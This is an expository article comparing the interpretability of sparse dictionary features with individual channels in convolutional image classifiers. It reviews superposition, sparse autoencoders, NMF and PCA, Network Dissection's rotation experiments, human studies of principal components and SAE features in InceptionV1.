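# Are Sparse Dictionary Features in Convolutional Networks More Interpretable than Channels?

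## Channels, dictionary features and what it means for one to be more interpretable

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position. Training sets the numbers in those filters, so no programmer decides what each one detects. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, began by examining filters one at a time. They found some that respond to curves or dog heads and others that respond to a mix of unrelated things. A more recent approach, sparse dictionary learning, looks for weighted mixtures of filters, hoping that each mixture will represent one recognizable thing. Whether these mixtures are easier to understand than single filters is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "understand" means, and papers on the subject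 measure different things.

### Activation vectors, channels and directions

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third runs over the layer's filters. The numbers at one position, one per filter, form an activation vector, so a layer with 256 filters and a 28 × 28 grid produces 784 activation vectors of 256 numbers each. The numbers for one filter across all positions form a channel. Many papers call a channel a neuron, but *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" for one filter at one position. In most convolutional networks, a function called ReLU follows the filters and replaces negative values with zero.

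A direction is a list of weights, one per channel. Its response to an activation vector is the dot product of the two, which is a weighted sum of the channel activations. A single channel is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, write the response as $f_u(x) = f(x)\cdot u$, where $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $u$ is the direction. They first average the activations over all positions, so each image supplies one vector. Other work keeps the positions separate, so a direction can respond to one corner of a photograph but not to the rest.

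Three networks come up repeatedly. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, dates from 2014 and splits most of its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. ResNet50 has fifty layers and adds shortcut connections that carry a block's input around the block. VGG16 is a plain stack of sixteen layers with small filters. The standard versions of all three were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 may be a slightly unfair test for alternatives to channels, because its channels are hard to improve on. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful".

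### Polysemantic channels and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated patterns. The best-known example in InceptionV1 is channel 4e:55. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Images synthesized to activate the channel contain recognizable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to only one pattern is monosemantic, or "pure" in the vocabulary of *Zoom In*.

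A channel counts as polysemantic only if the things it responds to are unrelated. Olah and colleagues also describe a channel that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. They do not call this channel polysemantic, even though the network detects the two orientations through separate pathways, because both are dog heads. Deciding whether a channel is polysemantic or just responds to varied images therefore depends as much on how we categorize the world as on the network.

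*Zoom In* describes a case that suggests why training might produce such channels. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car response is spread across several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves channels, because later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

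Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the idea into a general hypothesis. A layer with $n$ channels has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but in high dimensions it has room for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. There is less interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In their smallest demonstration, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

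When features outnumber channels, some channels must be polysemantic, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives from the pigeonhole principle. But polysemantic channels do not imply that features outnumber channels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A simpler cause is misalignment, where a layer has no more features than channels but the features' directions do not line up with the channels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives another cause, using an on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each call for a different output. The training loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The example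 concerns language models, but image classifiers usually train on the same cross-entropy loss. A polysemantic channel is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Finding a cleaner direction does not settle the matter either, because cleaner directions would also exist under misalignment alone.

### Two channels, three patterns

To see the effect of overlapping directions, suppose a layer has two channels. A cat face of strength 1 produces the activation vector (1, 0), a car front produces (0.6, 0.8) and a horse produces (0, 1). The numbers are invented, and the three patterns come from an illustration by Klindt and colleagues.

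| Pattern in the image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Dot product with the car direction | Sparse code (cat, car, horse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Car front | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) |

Both channels are polysemantic. Channel 1 responds to cats and cars, and channel 2 responds to cars and horses. Using the car direction, (0.6, 0.8), instead of a channel helps only partly, because the dot product is highest for cars but is still 0.8 for horses and 0.6 for cats.

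The last column comes from a different operation, which looks for a few patterns that add up to the activation vector. The vector (0.6, 0.8) can be rebuilt exactly as one car at strength 1, or as a cat at 0.6 plus a horse at 0.8. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so a rule that prefers small totals picks the car. That choice is wrong when the image patch really does contain a faint cat and a horse, so the method depends on patterns seldom occurring together. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) draws on the theory of compressed sensing for the general result that a sparse code can recover more underlying features than the layer has dimensions, if the features are sparse enough and some further conditions hold.

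### Sparse autoencoders

A dictionary feature is a direction learned by a method of this rebuilding kind. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most common such method in recent work. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used this form on the early layers of InceptionV1, with between two and eight times as many directions as input channels.

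The strengths come from an encoder, which in the version of Bricken and colleagues is one linear step followed by ReLU: $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

averaged over many activation vectors, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term, an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The SAE could dodge the charge by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by giving every direction length 1, and Gorton by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction.

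In the two-channel case, an encoder unit that computes 2.5 × channel 1 + 2.5 × channel 2 − 2.5, and then applies ReLU, gives 1 for the car and 0 for both animals, which the dot product could not do. But the unit is brittle, because a car at half strength gives 0 and a cat at double strength gives 2.5. A slower, iterative search for the smallest total would get both right. Bricken and colleagues knew of such stronger methods but preferred the SAE partly because it is weaker, since an iterative search might recover features that the network itself, with its simple layers, cannot access.

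### NMF, k-means and principal components

Non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF, starts from a table $A$ with one row per image (or image patch) and one column per channel. It looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes close to $A$:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \lVert A - Z D^\top \rVert_F$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and each row of $Z$ holds their strengths for one image. The subscript $F$ means that the error is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a study with human participants, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used CRAFT, a concept-extraction method built on NMF. They chose it partly because activations after ReLU cannot be negative, whereas an SAE can learn directions with negative entries that no real activation vector could point in. They also found NMF less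 sensitive to training settings.

NMF has no explicit sparsity penalty, but many strengths come out as zero because parts can only be added, never subtracted. This encourages sparsity less strongly than an SAE does. In the two-channel case, NMF can rebuild every vector perfectly by returning the two channels themselves, so it need not find the car direction. In practice, CRAFT fits a small dictionary to a selected set of images, and its features outnumber the channels only when dictionaries from many sets are pooled.

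K-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA) are older methods. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all four methods minimize the same reconstruction error but constrain the strengths and directions differently. K-means assigns each activation vector to one cluster and uses the cluster's average, its centroid, as the direction. PCA requires its directions to be perpendicular and lets all of them contribute to every image. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, and the figures below are for ResNet50.

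| Method | Restriction | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zero strengths | Change between data subsets (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative entries | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | One active direction per vector | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| SAE | Few active directions, encoder computes strengths | not compared | not compared | not compared |

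The paper describes its sparsity score as the share of strengths that are non-zero, but the score for a method that uses one direction at a time only makes sense if it is the share that are zero. PCA reconstructs the activations best, as a theorem guarantees, and its directions vary most between subsets of images.

If the three invented patterns were shown one at a time and equally often, k-means with three clusters would find the cat, car and horse directions exactly, but it would have to assign a picture of a cat beside a horse to a single cluster. The first principal component would run from cats at one end to horses at the other, so it would represent a contrast between two patterns rather than a single pattern. PCA strengths are also a linear function of the activations, unlike those of NMF and k-means. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that this non-linearity may be essential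 to good concept extraction, but presents this as a belief, not a result. Principal components are not dictionary features by the definition above, because nothing limits how many are active. They are a useful control because, if they looked as clean as SAE features, sparsity would not be what matters.

### Three claims behind "more interpretable"

The word "feature" makes it easy to assume too much. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They leaned towards the last but did not commit to it. A dictionary feature does not automatically meet either of the last two definitions. It is a direction that helped to reconstruct some activations using few features at a time, and three claims about it each need their own support.

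The most modest claim is that a direction's exemplars, the images or patches that activate it strongly, look alike. Colin and colleagues call this visual coherence and test it with people, who study a set of exemplars and then pick which of two new images belongs with them. Klindt and colleagues measure it automatically with an interpretability index, which averages the similarity among a direction's top five images. Such evidence comes mostly from the upper end of the activation range.

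A stronger claim is that the direction responds to one pattern at every activation level. Suppose, in the two-channel case, that car fronts reach strength 2 and the animals never exceed 1. If we rank images by their dot product with the car direction, every image above 0.8 shows a car, so the top exemplars are coherent. Below 0.8, faint cars are mixed with horses and cats, which the top exemplars cannot reveal. Gorton therefore sampled images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum. Bricken and colleagues measured the problem in a language model, where the pattern is easier to score automatically. One of their features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 98% of the text where the feature's activation exceeds 5, but only 25% where it is barely active. They argue that strong activations matter most because they have larger effects on the output. That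 is reasonable, but it does not make the weak activations monosemantic.

Synthetic images also help. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues drew curves of many orientations and curvatures and checked that the channels fired only near the expected orientation. They also rotated real exemplars and saw one channel stop firing as the channel for the neighbouring orientation started. A feature visualization, an image optimized to activate a unit, shows what causes a response and not merely what accompanies it. But *Feature Visualization* warns that the method generally yields one extreme example, which can hide other things the unit responds to. The visualizations of unit 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars only after the optimizer was set to make several dissimilar images.

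The claim that the network computes with the direction is of a different kind, because it concerns what happens after the activation, not before it. An SAE trains on activations alone, without information about what later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could therefore, in principle, reflect regularities in the data that play no part in the network's function. A commenter on the LessWrong post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the same concern, that activations can contain structure the model doesn't use, but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

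Evidence that a network uses a feature has to come from interventions or from weights. Bricken and colleagues set a feature's strength to zero and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Olah and colleagues read the weights into and out of curve detectors, found that later circle and spiral detectors use them as expected, and then wrote curve-detecting weights by hand that largely reproduced the originals' behaviour. Colin and colleagues measured how sensitive the class score is to each unit, and treated this separately from visual coherence. Sensitivity is the easiest of these tests to pass, because a mixture of channels will usually get some sensitivity from the channels it contains.

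Channels start with an advantage on this last claim, however varied their exemplars are, because the next layer's filters take channels as inputs. The network therefore uses 4e:55 directly, even though the channel responds to both cats and cars. The architecture doesn't guarantee this for a mixture of channels. A mixture's exemplars may be far more uniform than those of 4e:55, but that doesn't show what role it plays in the computation.

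## Whether channels are a privileged set of directions

Channels are only one way to choose directions in a layer. Any other full set of perpendicular directions holds the same information, and there are infinitely many such sets. Channels are a weak baseline for a dictionary if random directions are just as easy to interpret, and a stronger one if channels are unusually easy to interpret. Researchers have tested this by comparing channels with random directions and with directions fitted to a network's activations.

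One reason to expect channels to be special is that ReLU acts on each channel separately. For example, it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees to (1, 1), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Rotating the channels before a ReLU can therefore change what the network computes, even if we undo the rotation afterwards. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers have used such nonlinearities, anecdotally, to explain why any single neurons are interpretable. We can't tell from this argument how large the effect is.

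### Random directions judged by eye

An early comparison, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of those units. The paper concluded that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, not in individual units.

For each unit, they searched images that the network had not trained on for the ones that activated it most. They then repeated the search with random directions in place of units. They did this first with a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits, and then with AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. For the digits, they showed the top images for four units and four random directions, with captions. One unit was captioned "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction was captioned "lower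 left loop".

Szegedy and colleagues supported the claim only with these rows of images. They gave no score, no count of how many directions looked meaningful, and no ratings by people who didn't know which rows came from units. They also cautioned that top images don't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

Rows of similar images are weak evidence that channels are privileged, because almost any direction can produce them. In the invented two-channel layer from the previous section, cats give (1, 0), cars (0.6, 0.8) and horses (0, 1). An arbitrary direction such as (0.8, −0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with cats, 0 with cars and −0.6 with horses, so its top exemplars are all cats. More generally, if a layer's activations form clusters, the images furthest along a direction will often come from a single cluster. To distinguish channels from random directions, we need a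 test that uses more than the top few images.

### How Network Dissection scores a channel

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built such a test from labelled images. Their dataset, Broden, combines several older datasets and covers 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears, although scene and texture labels cover whole images. The method scores each channel as follows:

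1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map, which is the grid of its activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask by interpolation, and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Measure how well that region overlaps with the pixels labelled with each concept.

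The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. For channel $k$ and concept $c$ it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that the channel picks out and $L_c(x)$ is the region that carries the label. The numerator counts pixels in both regions and the denominator counts pixels in either. The sums run over the whole dataset, apart from images with no labels of the concept's type.

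A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions with the same total area need to share only about 8% of that area to reach it. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They gave each detector only its best-matching label and counted the different labels in each layer, which they called the number of unique detectors. Ten channels labeled "dog" therefore add one to the count.

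The count is weak evidence of whether a channel is monosemantic. A channel that responds to cats and cars can still count as a cat detector or a car detector, because the method keeps only the best label for each channel. Bau and colleagues illustrate one GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) detector that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The method can also miss a monosemantic channel if Broden has no label for its pattern. For instance, Broden drops positional words such as "left" and "top", so it has no separate labels for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

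Bau and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the automatic labels. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only channels that people had already found interpretable (194 of the 256 in conv5). The automatic labels are therefore reasonable for late layers but poor for early ones, where Broden has few labels for what the channels detect.

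### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues used the count to test the 2013 claim. If most directions in a layer matched some concept, replacing the channels with random directions would change which concepts appeared but not how many. If training had aligned concepts with individual channels, the replacement would lower the count.

Network Dissection tested conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. It applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer's 256-dimensional activation space and scored the rotated activations $Qf(x)$ instead of the original $f(x)$. Each new direction mixes all 256 channels. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 and no channel dominates. The directions stay perpendicular, and the rotation loses no information.

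The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the channels unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ applies the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew, and even a modest rotation reduced it. The drop is therefore unlikely to have come from one unlucky choice of directions.

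*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two more AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scenes and one on ImageNet. The detector count fell in both networks, and it fell more in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

The rotation did not make the layer less useful for classification. If $g$ stands for the later layers, the network $g(Q^\top r)$ gives the same output for the rotated activations $r = Qf(x)$ as $g$ gives for $f(x)$. To check that a network could also learn from rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the rest, once with the rotation and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. A layer can therefore lose most of its unique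 detectors and still support almost the same accuracy.

One of their examples helps explain why the 2013 comparison came out differently. They looked for the rotated direction that best detected heads. Its top image patches were so consistent that it would have passed as a head detector by eye, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at top images, where random directions look most interpretable.

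### What the rotation leaves open

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) gives a suitably narrow summary of the result, that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Bau and colleagues make the stronger claim that the channels represent "a meaningful decomposition learned by the network". This is harder to justify from the experiment, because they compared the channels only with random alternatives.

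Random directions are very unlikely to include good mixtures, even if the layer contains many. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.06 with any chosen target, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. Even the closest of 256 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.2. If conv5 contained a thousand mixtures that each responded to one pattern perfectly, a random rotation would miss nearly all of them, and the count would still drop. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a method that searches for good mixtures would do better than channels. Bau and colleagues expected that some concepts would align with combinations of several units, but they measured single units to find out how far the network had already separated the concepts.

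How special channels are also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the baseline (50.5% against about 50.0%) but had markedly fewer unique detectors. They tentatively suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes while it learns. ResNets normally use batch normalization too, but a 152-layer ResNet had the most unique detectors of the five architectures they compared, so the technique doesn't prevent channels from matching concepts.

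### Principal components against channels

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the units of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with a set of fitted directions, the principal components of each layer's activations. They concluded that the most important components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important units. Dey (2021) had already reported a version of this comparison in a master's thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*.

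Dey and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the network's function. Their first measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a given number of directions accounts for. In fc1, the first fully connected layer after AlexNet's convolutional layers, the first 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share with individual units took the 2,782 with the highest variance.

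PCA had to explain the most variance, because the theorem that guarantees it the best reconstruction also guarantees this. The size of the gap, however, shows that units in fc1 vary together and do not act as separate detectors. But fc1 is not a convolutional layer, and each of its units gives a single number for the whole image, so we can infer little about channels from the figure.

They also measured completeness by removing directions from a layer one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and recording how ImageNet accuracy fell. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of units. This shows that the network depends on the space that the leading components span. It is weaker evidence that individual components are natural parts of the computation, because each leading component carries more of the layer's variance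 than any single unit. Removing equal amounts of variance would test this better.

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues ran a study with 22 participants. For each principal component or unit, they chose points along its range and made a strip of images showing what the network responds to at each point. Participants saw each strip in the correct order and shuffled, then picked the version with a coherent transition from left to right. Chance accuracy was 50%. Average accuracy was higher for principal components than for units in every layer of AlexNet, with the largest differences in one convolutional layer (conv2) and two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2).

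A participant can succeed at this task by noticing that images change gradually, even if the two ends of the strip show unrelated things, so the task measures something different from visual coherence. For example, the cat-to-horse component of the invented two-channel layer might give a strip that is easy to put in order. The study supports the claim that people can follow changes along principal components, but it doesn't show that the components are monosemantic.

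Two design choices may also have put units at a disadvantage. Dey and colleagues took activations before ReLU, so a strip for a unit can include negative values that ReLU would set to zero. Even a clean detector need not produce an orderly progression in that range. They also picked the units with the highest variance. A channel that responds strongly to one rare object can have low variance because it is inactive on most images, and such channels may be among the easiest to interpret. Neither choice is enough to dismiss the result, but both limit how far it extends beyond these units and this task.

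### Different fitting methods find different directions

Principal components are only one set of fitted directions. An earlier workshop paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), compared several methods on an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges. The filters were known to differ in frequency, angle and phase (the order of light and dark), so each method's results could be checked. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, perhaps because its directions must be perpendicular. NMF recovered none of the three.

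NMF may have failed because of how Dey and colleagues made the images. They optimized each image to match the angle of a target activation vector and ignored the vector's length. If we move along one NMF direction while keeping the others at zero, only the length changes, so every point has the same target angle and should give much the same image. PCA avoids this problem because its points start from the average activation vector, so moving along a component changes the angle too. Dey and colleagues suggested instead that NMF's ban on negative values was responsible. In either case, the result is poor evidence that NMF directions are hard to interpret.

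Dey and colleagues then applied PCA and ICA to the first two layers of InceptionV1. They used earlier descriptions of the channels to list seven properties they expected to find, including edge angle and several colour contrasts. ICA with 16 components recovered all seven in both layers. PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. They judged the results themselves, knowing what they were looking for, and acknowledged the danger of confirmation bias. The comparison still shows that different methods fitted to the data can give noticeably different directions in the same layer.

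### What a dictionary has to beat

The rotation experiment and the principal-component study are compatible. Training can pull concepts towards individual channels, so that channels do much better than random mixtures. It can also leave many concepts spread over several channels, so that a fitted mixture does better still. Szegedy and colleagues were right to doubt that channels were the best directions, but their evidence couldn't show that channels were no better than random ones.

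These results don't support a firm ranking, however, because Bau and colleagues counted matches with labelled concepts, while Dey and colleagues tested whether people could follow a gradual change. A direction could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neither group scored random directions, channels and principal components together. Klindt and colleagues came closer by applying one automated score to channels and several kinds of fitted direction. Similar scores for k-means, NMF and SAEs on ResNet50 should be grouped with the other automated results.

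For sparse dictionary learning, the important point is that PCA is neither sparse nor overcomplete, meaning that it never has more directions than the layer has channels. If PCA can beat channels on some measure, an SAE might beat them on the same measure for the same reason, simply because it fits its directions to the data. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* likewise points to earlier work in which ordinary dimensionality reduction found directions that encode single features. What a win for an SAE feature means therefore depends on its opponent:

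| SAE features score higher than | Possible reasons for the difference |
|---|---|
| Random directions | Almost anything that ties directions to the data or to the network, since channels also beat random directions |
| Channels | Fitting to the data, sparsity, or a larger number of directions |
| Principal components of the same layer | Sparsity, a larger number of directions, freedom from perpendicularity, or the SAE's nonlinear encoder |
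| Features of an equally sparse SAE with only as many features as channels | Mainly the larger number of directions |

Controls with untrained networks would address a separate question, which is whether the coherence depends on learning at all.

Having more directions may raise a score by giving each feature room for a direction of its own, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But it also provides more chances to match something by luck, and more candidates from which a researcher can pick the best. The number of directions can matter even without a dictionary. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, the layer had many more unique detectors, although classification accuracy hardly changed. Widening it again, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, added few new concepts. A dictionary with several times as many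 directions as the layer has channels could gain in the same way, so a fair test has to compare equal numbers of directions or report the share that are interpretable.

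## Dataset examples of dictionary features in InceptionV1

In a short 2024 workshop paper, Gorton made what appears to be the first direct comparison of dictionary features with channels in InceptionV1. The paper covers the network's first five layers, where channels mostly respond to edges, colours, textures, curves and object boundaries. Gorton shows one SAE feature from each layer beside the channel most similar to it, with a set of dataset examples and a synthetic image for each. This choice of pairing affects the result of the comparison.

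Gorton trained the SAEs on ImageNet photographs, sampling ten positions from each, until they had processed 5 billion activation vectors. Most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small activations. To save computing time, Gorton favoured positions with large activations, so the dictionaries probably fit strongly activated patches better than weakly activated ones. The other settings varied by layer.

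| Layer | Part of the layer | Directions per channel | L1 penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | All channels | 2 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | All channels | 4 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | All channels | 4 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 3 × 3 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 5 × 5 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |

In the last two layers, Gorton trained SAEs on a single branch because each feature seemed likely to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. An experiment that Gorton later added as an appendix shows that this was too optimistic. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and some features had almost none there. The directions from the single-branch SAEs may therefore be parts of directions that span several branches. Gorton argues that this doesn't invalidate the features in the paper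 but means that the method missed others.

### Why the exemplars come from ten intervals

Gorton drew examples at random from ten equal activation intervals to avoid the "interpretability illusion" that Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They picked random neurons from the final layer of BERT, a language model, and examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each one. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

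The illusion was common. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how similar sentences cluster together, which is probably also why random directions in AlexNet gave rows of similar images.

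Sampling by interval guards against part of this problem. If a direction just happens to have one cluster at its far end, images from the lower intervals will come from other clusters and show different things. But Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and Gorton's exemplars all come from ImageNet, which was also the training data for the network and the SAEs. A feature could look coherent in every interval on ImageNet and still respond to something unrelated in other images, such as medical scans.

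*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) had already examined channel 379 of mixed3b across its whole range of activations. Cammarata took a fixed number of images from each activation interval and, without seeing the activations, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing a different way. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with good curves at the top and imperfect ones lower down.

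The weak activations were harder to judge. Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that activated the channel slightly, although tracing the channel's inputs revealed faint curves in many of them. Tracing also helped with the strongest activations, many of which came from images of clocks. The channel could have been a clock detector, judging from the exemplars alone. Interval sampling can't correct this kind of mistake if the misleading object appears at every activation level.

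Equal activation intervals also contain different numbers of images. The positive activations of channel 379 follow an exponential distribution, so strong ones are rare. Suppose a feature's positive activations are also exponentially distributed, with an average of one tenth of the maximum. The lowest of ten intervals then contains 63% of them. The top five together contain less than 1%, but take up half of a display that gives every interval the same space.

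Cammarata and colleagues suggest weighting each case by its activation, as a rough measure of how much it affects later layers. In the exponential example, the lowest interval then accounts for 26% of the total and the top five for about 4%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of channel 379's activation. That is modest for one of the best-understood channels in the network, though Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. Gorton gives no comparable figure for any SAE feature, so we can't tell whether SAE features would do better.

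### Brightness gradients and furry boundaries

Gorton names units by layer, type and number, with "f" for an SAE feature and "n" for a neuron (a channel). Feature conv2d1/f/196 responds to brightness gradients, where a patch goes from dark to light, and Gorton describes it as relatively monosemantic. The channel that contributes most to representing it, conv2d1/n/44, looks much less monosemantic, and researchers who had earlier sorted the layer's channels into families could not assign it to one.

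An SAE can also be used to take a channel apart. The SAE rebuilds the whole activation vector, so it rebuilds each channel's activation too:

$$x_n \approx b_n + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,n}$$

Here $x_n$ is the activation of channel $n$, and $d_{i,n}$ is the weight that feature $i$ gives to that channel. The SAE divides the channel into the features with the largest weights. For conv2d1/n/44, these include brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns (edges at a particular angle, regardless of which side is darker).

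This feature is easier to describe than its nearest channel. The channel is less clearly polysemantic than 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, because brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges are all local changes in an image. Someone with different categories might consider them related.

In mixed3b, the difference is smaller. Feature mixed3b/f/95 responds to object boundaries in general. Its largest weight is on mixed3b/n/376, a channel that responds to boundaries but prefers those with fur on one side. The SAE splits this channel into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. The channel was already fairly easy to understand, and the split makes its description more precise rather than separating unrelated concepts.

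The channel may also detect only boundaries, but respond more strongly to some than to others. Suppose its activation is 1 for an ordinary boundary and 1.5 for a furry one. We could describe this as two features, with fur adding 0.5, or as one boundary detector that responds more strongly to fur. A dictionary with eight directions per channel has room for a separate fur feature if furry boundaries are common enough, which they may be because ImageNet contains many images of dogs. We can't tell from the exemplars which description fits the network better.

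Gorton also found features that closely match known curve-detecting channels, and others for orientations that no channel covered.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report. Gorton believes its examples represent a general trend but does not try to show this systematically. One clear example is enough to show that an SAE can find an interpretable feature that no single channel displays. But the five dictionaries contain thousands of features, and the paper describes only a handful, which Gorton selected and judged. We can't infer from these examples how often a feature is cleaner than a channel, or whether the average feature is cleaner.

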